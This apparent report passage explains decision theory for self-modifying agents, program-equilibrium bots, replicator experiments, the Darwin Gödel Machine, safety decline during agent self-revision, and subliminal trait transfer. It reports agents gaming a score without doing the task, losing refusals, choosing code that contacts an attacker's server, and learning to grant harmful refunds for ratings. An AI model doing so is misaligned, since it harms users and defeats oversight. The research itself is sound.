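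The other idea is to treat a choice as the output of a program, wherever that program runs. The Sunday predictor works out what A's program will do, so if the program's output is "one box", the predictor's calculation gives the same result and the million is in the box. An updateless robot therefore takes one box from both predictors and has nothing to gain on Monday from rewriting itself. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, also uses this idea. An agent that follows it chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best results, given everything else that depends on the same function.

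Both theories need an account of what would have happened if a program had produced a different output. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory one. They examined a version that searches for proofs of statements such as "if the program selects this policy, the outcome will be that one", starting with the best outcome. Suppose it evaluates a trivial program that always selects Low. Logic counts any "if" statement with a false first part as true, so the search can prove that selecting Medium leads to the best outcome, even when High would be better. The error doesn't occur when the procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it won't select some policy, it would select that policy, contradicting the proof.

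Another difficulty is that an updateless agent may still gain from rewriting itself when other players can read a simple program but can't predict a complicated one. Vladimir Slepnev illustrates this with a game in which a person and an updateless agent that can simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. If the agent could first turn itself into a simple program that always writes 9, while the person watched, the person would do best to write 1.

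### The reply of causal decision theorists

Many philosophers would take both boxes even though they know that one-boxers end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, argued that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose irrationally. Whatever is in the opaque box on Wednesday, a robot that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than it would have got by taking only the opaque one.

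On this view, having a good reason to become another kind of agent doesn't show that an agent currently chooses wrongly, since someone could pay it to become any kind. Suppose a billionaire offers a million dollars to any robot that rewrites itself to always pick the alphabetically first option. Most robots should accept, whatever decision theory they follow, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* includes a harsher example from Filan, in which someone works out which decision theory you use, then punches you if it is the wrong one and pays you a million dollars if it isn't.

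One-boxers answer that these cases depend on how an agent decides, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes. Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, told Filan that most people would probably agree a fair problem should depend only on behaviour, though he thinks this condition isn't enough. A causal theorist can also object that the predictor rewards predicted behaviour, and the actual choice on Wednesday can only gain or lose the agent $1,000.

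Both sides of this argument agree that a causal agent should rewrite itself on Monday if it can, so we don't need to resolve the argument to know what the agent will build. A causal theorist can consistently hold that the theory gives the right advice every day, which is to rewrite on Monday and, failing that, to take both boxes on Wednesday. This defends the theory as an account of rational choice, but it doesn't stop an agent that can change its decision procedure from replacing it.

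### Botworld's Prisoner's Dilemma

The game between copies is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Exploring Botworld* includes a version with the same payoffs. Each robot starts in its own player's home square, carrying an item worth $1 to that player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either moves to the other player's home square or stays put.

As in every Botworld game, each player scores the value of the items that robots hold in that player's home square. If both robots stay, each player has an item worth $1. If both move, each player has the other's item, worth $2. If only the left robot moves, the right player has both items, worth $1 + $2 = $3, and the left player has nothing.

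| | Right robot moves | Right robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot moves** | 2 each | Left 0, right 3 |
| **Left robot stays** | Left 3, right 0 | 1 each |

A robot that stays adds $1 to its own player's score, whatever the other robot does, and denies the other player $2. Two causal robots therefore both stay.

Botworld robots can inspect only robots in their own square, so in this game neither robot can read the other's code before choosing. Game theorists study a variant in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could score more by submitting a different one, so neither has a reason to rewrite their program before the other reads it.

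### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two CliqueBots both cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

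Suppose robots A and B both run CliqueBot, and A adds one space to its program. The programs no longer match, so both robots stay and the players get 1 each. Translating the program into another language or making it faster has the same effect. Oesterheld gives the example of two programs, "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". They put the same rule in a different order, so each stays when it meets the other.

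A does even worse if its new program still looks for the old code. A then moves because B still has that code, but B stays, so A's player gets 0 and B's gets 3. The two robots keep cooperating only if they make exactly the same change and each looks for the new code. Omega's register check in the Precommitment game is less strict because it covers only part of Rob's memory.

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved programs, but Barasz and colleagues point out that all the reasoning about which programs belong on it then happens outside CliqueBot. A successor that nobody thought of in advance won't be on the list. Looser checks of the text can accept programs that should be rejected. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for certain words, and he thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

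### Programs that cooperate on proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a robot that moves exactly when it can prove in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, that the other robot will move. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never moves when the other robot stays.

When two FairBots meet, it might seem that each must wait for the other for ever. Let *a* be the statement that robot A moves and *b* the statement that robot B moves. If there is a proof of *a*, B finds it and moves, and if there is a proof of *b*, A finds it and moves. Peano arithmetic can establish both facts from the programs:

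$$\Box a\rightarrow b,\qquad \Box b\rightarrow a.$$

A proof that both robots move is also a proof that each does, so

$$\Box(a\wedge b)\rightarrow(a\wedge b).$$

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves that both robots move. Each robot finds a proof that the other moves, so both move and the players get 2 each. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to trusting a successor, but it helps here because the two programs guarantee that provability implies truth for just the statement needed, that both robots move.

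FairBot tolerates many rewrites. If A tidies its program or translates it into another language, B can still prove that A moves. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot treats any two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that they behave alike towards everyone. A and B can even use proof systems that contradict each other, as long as both include a sound common core strong enough for the argument.

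An agent can also change how it decides. FairBot moves if it can prove that the other robot will move, so it moves for a robot that always moves and earns its player 2 when staying would earn 3. PrudentBot moves only if it can also prove that the other robot would stay against a robot that always stays. It therefore stays against the robot that always moves, but still moves for FairBot and for a copy of itself. It needs a system stronger than Peano arithmetic for the second proof, because proving that FairBot would stay means proving that FairBot's search for a proof will fail, and Peano arithmetic can't prove this without assuming its own consistency.

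### Rewrites that proof does not tolerate

A real program can search only through proofs up to some length *k*. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch showed that two such FairBots defect if *k* is too small for any useful proof and cooperate if it is large enough. The two programs' limits don't have to be equal. But if A shortens its search to save time, its limit may fall below the length needed for cooperation. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit value for that length as an open problem.

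Reversing the test also ends cooperation. Suppose A now stays if it can prove that B will stay, and moves otherwise. Two such robots both stay, because Löb's theorem now guarantees a proof that they will, even though the rule sounds at least as friendly as FairBot's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when A meets a FairBot, B, a question that Critch and others had left open. Swapping the words "move" and "stay" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. FairBot never moves when its opponent stays, so B stays and A moves. A's player gets 0 and B's gets 3, for every *k*.

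Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using a specific proof system. They also found rewrites whose effect nobody knows. Suppose A's new program searches for a proof that B is one particular program, stays if it finds one, and moves otherwise. B is a FairBot and not that program, so A will move. To move too, B has to prove within its own limit that A's search fails, and that proof may be longer than any the search covers. Whether it fits within B's limit depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. If it fits, the players get 2 each, and if it doesn't, A's player gets 0 and B's gets 3.

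### Programs that simulate each other

Proving anything about a large neural network can be difficult or impossible. A robot could instead run its opponent's program and copy its choice, but two such robots would simulate each other without end. To prevent this, Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that the robot should, with a small probability ε, choose without running its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the program and copies the resulting choice.

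When two of these robots meet, the chain of simulations stops sooner or later at one that moves without looking. All the others copy that choice, so both robots always move. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average. Suppose A rewrites itself to stay with probability *d*. Its player gains *d* dollars from staying, but B now moves with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*d*. The player's expected score is

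$$d+2\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)d\bigr)=2-(1-2\epsilon)\,d,$$

which is less than 2 whenever ε is below ½. With ε = 0.05, a robot that always stays earns 1.1.

This design tolerates any rewrite that leaves A's choices the same, even one that makes A's program unreadable. A can also change its own ε, and can even set it to 0 because B's ε will still end the chain. But if both robots set their ε to 0, neither ever reaches a decision.

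With three programs, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε others on average, so the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates the others with the first few numbers removed, which puts them in earlier rounds, so the simulations eventually end.

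Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable outcome, even a lopsided one, that gives every player more than the others could limit that player to. In Botworld's game, for example, the left robot might move 60% of the time while the right robot always moves. The left player then expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and the right player expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is still more than 1.

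Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every such outcome. If a robot defects at random with a low probability, two others that simulate it separately may not both catch it, so they can't coordinate a punishment. The 2024 paper left open exactly which outcomes remain possible, and Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that the question still had no complete answer.

The version with shared numbers judges programs by what they do, except that it can punish a program for reading private random numbers. No algorithm can always tell whether such numbers affect a program's choice, so the simulator checks only whether the program reads them. If A rewrites itself to read a private random number and ignore it, the others may stop cooperating even though A's behaviour stays the same.

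### Which changes leave cooperation intact

If A and B start with the same program and only A rewrites itself, whether B still moves depends on how B tests its opponent.

| A's new program | B requires an exact copy | B requires a proof | B simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule in different code | Stays | Moves, if its search is long enough | Moves |
| Always moves | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| Always moves, but in code too complex for proofs | Stays | Stays | Moves |
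| Moves only because its own proof search fails | Stays | Unknown | Moves |
| Always stays | Stays | Stays | Moves with probability ε |

A change passes the second and third tests as long as A still moves and B's method can confirm that it does. Both tests also depend on B seeing the program that will actually act. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the ordinary game. In Botworld's game, this means both robots stay. A causal robot that can secretly rewrite itself after B has read it would do so and gain a dollar.

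Even when agents have full access to each other's code, no program can be sure of cooperation from every other agent. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent can reward or punish any feature of another's code, so for any rewrite, someone could write a program that cooperates with the old version but not the new one. They also describe their setting as artificial, because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

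None of the three tests checks an agent's goal. If A switches from collecting boxes to collecting stones, a B that requires a proof or runs a simulation will keep cooperating as long as A still moves. Only the exact-copy test would detect the change, and it would react the same way to an extra space in A's code.

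## Experiments with programs that copy or rewrite programs

FairBot and PrudentBot are simple enough that people can prove how they will behave. For most programs, it is easier to run them and watch. Programmers at Bell Labs did this in 1961 with Darwin, a game in which programs in one computer competed to stop each other from running. Later experimenters used much larger populations of programs, and in the last few years they have used language models that edit the code around them.

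### Core War and Tierra

In Core War, the 1984 game that some readers compared with Botworld, programs take turns executing one instruction each, and a program loses when it tries to execute an invalid instruction. A program can therefore win by overwriting part of its opponent. The smallest well-known program, the Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next memory slot and then runs there. One winning strategy was to replicate, since a program with many copies can survive losing a few.

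People write Core War programs to win, so the goal belongs to the player, as in Botworld. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built a world without players, called Tierra. He wrote one self-copying program, put it into memory, and let random errors alter its descendants. The programs competed for processor time and memory, but nobody scored them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how they diversified, with results that included parasitism and symbiosis.

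A Tierra parasite has no working copying code, so it runs a neighbouring program's code to produce another parasite. In this report's terms, the neighbour's code builds a successor that is unlike the neighbour and competes with the neighbour's own copies for space. A later system, Avida, gives extra running time to programs that carry out certain calculations. Both systems start with a handwritten replicator, so they can't show how copying begins.

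### Replicators from random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left out the handwritten ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 2^17 programs, about 131,000, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Of the 256 possible bytes, only ten are commands. These move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or form loops. In each round, the computer does the following:

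1. It pairs the programs at random.
2. It joins each pair into a single tape of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the tape until the program ends or has read 2^13 characters.
4. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Code and data share the tape, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. Random mutation also changes bytes at a low rate.

Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. One replicator copies itself onto its partner byte by byte in reverse order. The reversed copy also works because the program's code is a palindrome.

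A replicator might have been among the random programs at the start, or mutations might have produced it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both explanations with further sets of 1,000 runs.

| Starting soup | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutations | 128 | 0.3% |
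| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

Mutations can't be essential, because takeovers are at least as common without them. The short runs are evidence against the other explanation, that most replicators are present at the start. A single handwritten replicator takes over within 128 rounds about a fifth of the time, and in the remaining runs other programs may well overwrite it first. If replicators present at the start do about as well as the handwritten one, the 0.3% figure suggests that only about 1.4% of random soups contain one. Most replicators must therefore arise later, when programs change themselves and each other.

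Whether replicators arise depends on the programming language. In a variant of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write is 60 bytes long, though a modified version of the language allows one of 25 bytes. When they put such a program into the soup, it often took over quickly. They suspect that replicators this long are too rare to arise by chance. A copy command helps replicators much as the Build command helps Botworld's robots.

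Whatever gets copied persists in these worlds. Suppose a replicator also carried 20 bytes that counted boxes. Damage to those bytes wouldn't stop it from copying itself, so after many rounds few of its descendants would still count correctly. In Coreworld, an earlier system of this kind, two-instruction replicators often took over, while a more complex handwritten one died out because it made too many errors when copying itself.

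This isn't goal stability, because the programs have no goal that their successors could keep or lose. Not every replicator can even be described as having the goal of spreading its own code. In one Forth world with a single long tape, a typical replicator copied the beginning of the *next* replicator on the tape instead of its own.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs that write software at least have a task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent, a Python program that passes a task to a language model and gives it tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and edits files. The underlying language models stay fixed throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes all the edits and attempts the tasks of one benchmark, SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempts those of the other, Polyglot. The agent can rewrite only the Python code around the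 model, which includes its instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. Each of the 80 iterations has five steps:

1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
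5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The probability of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has neglected. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two that did worse than their parents.

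Zhang and colleagues measured performance on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the design removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
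| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from the tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had favoured agents that happened to suit its own tasks. The best SWE-bench agent also worked with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, with gains of only 1.3 percentage points using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of o3-mini. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

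The useful edits were ordinary engineering improvements. The first agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, but later agents could replace a single passage. Other agents attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. In a side experiment with a different objective, one variant raised its score without doing the intended task.

### Testing instead of proving

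The original Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because even an obviously useful change, such as adding a testing tool, may make the model that uses it perform worse. They instead accept a child agent based on its test results. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, since no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

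Tests cover only the tasks that someone runs. Tětek and colleagues constructed a chain of policies that performs well for 66 steps and badly from then on, so it would pass any test shorter than 66 steps. A proof about all the successor's future actions would rule out such a chain.

Testing also lets through changes that destroy the agent. Only 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code. These failures are tolerable because the parent remains in the archive and can try again, whereas an AIXItl that ruined its own program in Botworld would have no second chance. This works only because something outside the agent keeps the old version and decides when to use it.

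### An outside score is not an agent's choice

In Everitt and colleagues' goal-preservation theorem, an agent compares possible successors by its own utility function and installs the one it prefers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent receives a proposal from another model and writes the child's code, then a fixed program tests the child and decides whether to keep it. The parent does not choose its successor, and might prefer a different child or none at all.

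Selection of this kind can raise scores even if the edits are no better than chance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examined 145 edits from the public logs, each prompted by one randomly chosen failure. The edits repaired 8.3% of the failures that prompted them, compared with 11.6% of the parents' other failures. Targeted repairs should have made the first figure higher. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0 points).

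A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after allowing for noise in the tests. Suppose a parent has ten children whose true changes follow a bell curve with that spread and an average of zero. The best of the ten will be about 10 points better than the parent, on average. A procedure that can identify that child and build on it will make progress even though the typical edit doesn't improve the score.

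Rong He simulated the whole search with edits that had no effect on average.

| Version | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

The simulation used measurements from the same runs, so it shows that selection would be enough to explain the scores but doesn't rule out other causes. But the ranges in the first two rows overlap so much that one run of each version can't establish that agents do better by editing themselves. There is also no sign in the logs that better agents make better edits, though agents that edited themselves produced working children more often than the fixed editor did.

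The failure logs may still have been useful. An edit that removes a cause shared by all of a parent's failures would help with all of them equally, and this test wouldn't detect that benefit. In a separate experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had a repair rate 20 points higher with feedback about the particular failure than with feedback about a similar one. The gain for another small model was 7 points and not statistically significant.

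None of this contradicts the theorems about goal preservation, because the experiment doesn't meet their assumptions. A closer test would offer an agent several successors whose goals differ in known ways, let it predict what each would do, and install the one it picked. The Darwin Gödel Machine would also be poorly suited to detecting goal changes, because much of what its agents tend to do comes from the language model, which they can't alter.

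### Agents that edit how they edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step in which o1 proposes an improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step inside the program that the agent may rewrite. Each agent has one part that performs tasks and another that edits both parts. The new system roughly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and did better at judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, where skill at the task doesn't imply skill at editing code.

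Over time, the editing part acquired a lasting memory and a way to track performance. The researchers then took agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the editing part. So a procedure for building successors can itself improve, and the improvements can carry over to other work.

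The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. It also reports some preliminary attempts to improve the selection of parents. An agent that controlled both the selection and the tests would come closer to choosing its own successors, but it could also make the tests easier. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on the same design, still uses the fixed rule to choose parents.

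Two other systems change what guides the search. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the combined performance of its descendants instead of its own score. This resembles Orseau and Ring's measure, which values an initial program by everything that follows from it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between tasks and between family lines, whereas earlier systems based it on a single failed attempt. Both systems aim to produce better coding agents, and neither measures whether an agent's goal stays the same.

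### Whether safe conduct survives self-revision

Language models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests. If an agent revises itself only to do better at its tasks, this behaviour may weaken without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that revised themselves by training on data they had generated, storing memories, making tools, or rearranging their workflow.

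Two of the experiments used the same set of requests for harmful code before and after the revisions.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimization | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first agent used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and stored strategies drawn from ordinary software problems. The remedy was to tell it to treat these memories as references, not rules. The second used Qwen2.5-72B. Its final workflow produced three answers and selected one, and the selection step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. The remedy was a reminder to consider safety when selecting.

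Shao and colleagues followed two models through 200 steps of self-training and saw their safety decline steadily, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training for one such model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory could have a more sudden effect. A simulated customer service agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 of the simulation, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a related test, the researchers wrote memories for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, recording past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models given these memories chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business, which they never did without the memories.

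These last figures show how easily misleading experience can influence an agent, but not how often agents collect such experience, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In the tests of tools, agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The study doesn't compare this with how the same agents behaved before they revised themselves, so they may have been careless from the start.

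It is also unclear whether the memory experiments involve a change of goal. The language model's weights don't change, so an agent with new memories may still be following its original policy, like the robot that learns where the boxes usually are. Self-training does change the weights, and so the policy, but a refusal rate measures only one kind of behaviour. It could fall because the model cares less about harm or because it has become worse at recognising harm.

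Before storing a memory or adopting a workflow, an agent that protects its goal would have to consider how doing so will affect its later behavior. The agents in these experiments had no such step. They were closer to the ignorant agent, which assumes that its revisions won't affect its later choices. So the results don't show that agents fail to preserve their goals when they try to.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing evidence doesn't establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. It adds that anyone who finds a decline still has to determine which part of the process caused it, such as which experiences the agent kept or when it used them.

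### Traits that pass through training data

A developer can also build a successor by training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can acquire a trait of the teacher's from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a teacher told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on these sequences sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

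Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but it doesn't occur with every model or training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for GPT-4o.

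Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats, dogs or tigers would pass between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. When OLMo taught Qwen, all three preferences ended at or below their starting levels, with tigers falling from 8.4% of answers to 2.6%. When Qwen taught OLMo, dogs rose from 11.9% to 13.2%, but tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The paper counts this as no transfer. Still, a shared base model may not always be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

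At a few positions in the number sequences, teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding these positions from the student during training removes most of the effect. The paper also describes a possible mechanism. Telling the teacher to love cats works roughly like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector during training.

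Abilities can also pass to a student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), accuracy at counting letters was 27.3% without transfer and 59.8% in the best student. The best steering vector reached 48.8%, so a single vector doesn't account for everything the student learned. Every student remained worse than its teacher at predicting the outputs of a randomly generated neural network.

A Botworld robot specifies what goes into every register of the robot it builds, whereas a teacher that continues number sequences may pass on traits without choosing to, and the student may not acquire exactly the same ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers with different favourite colours. Sometimes a student's preference for a related colour increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. An agent that trained its successor this way could therefore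 pass on traits it didn't mean to and fail to pass on its goal accurately.

Treating these traits as goals is difficult for another reason. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that studies of preferences have used teachers that like the thing in question, such as owls. A student that then names owls more often may have acquired the teacher's liking for them, or only a tendency to mention them. A teacher that hated owls might produce a student that mentions them just as often.
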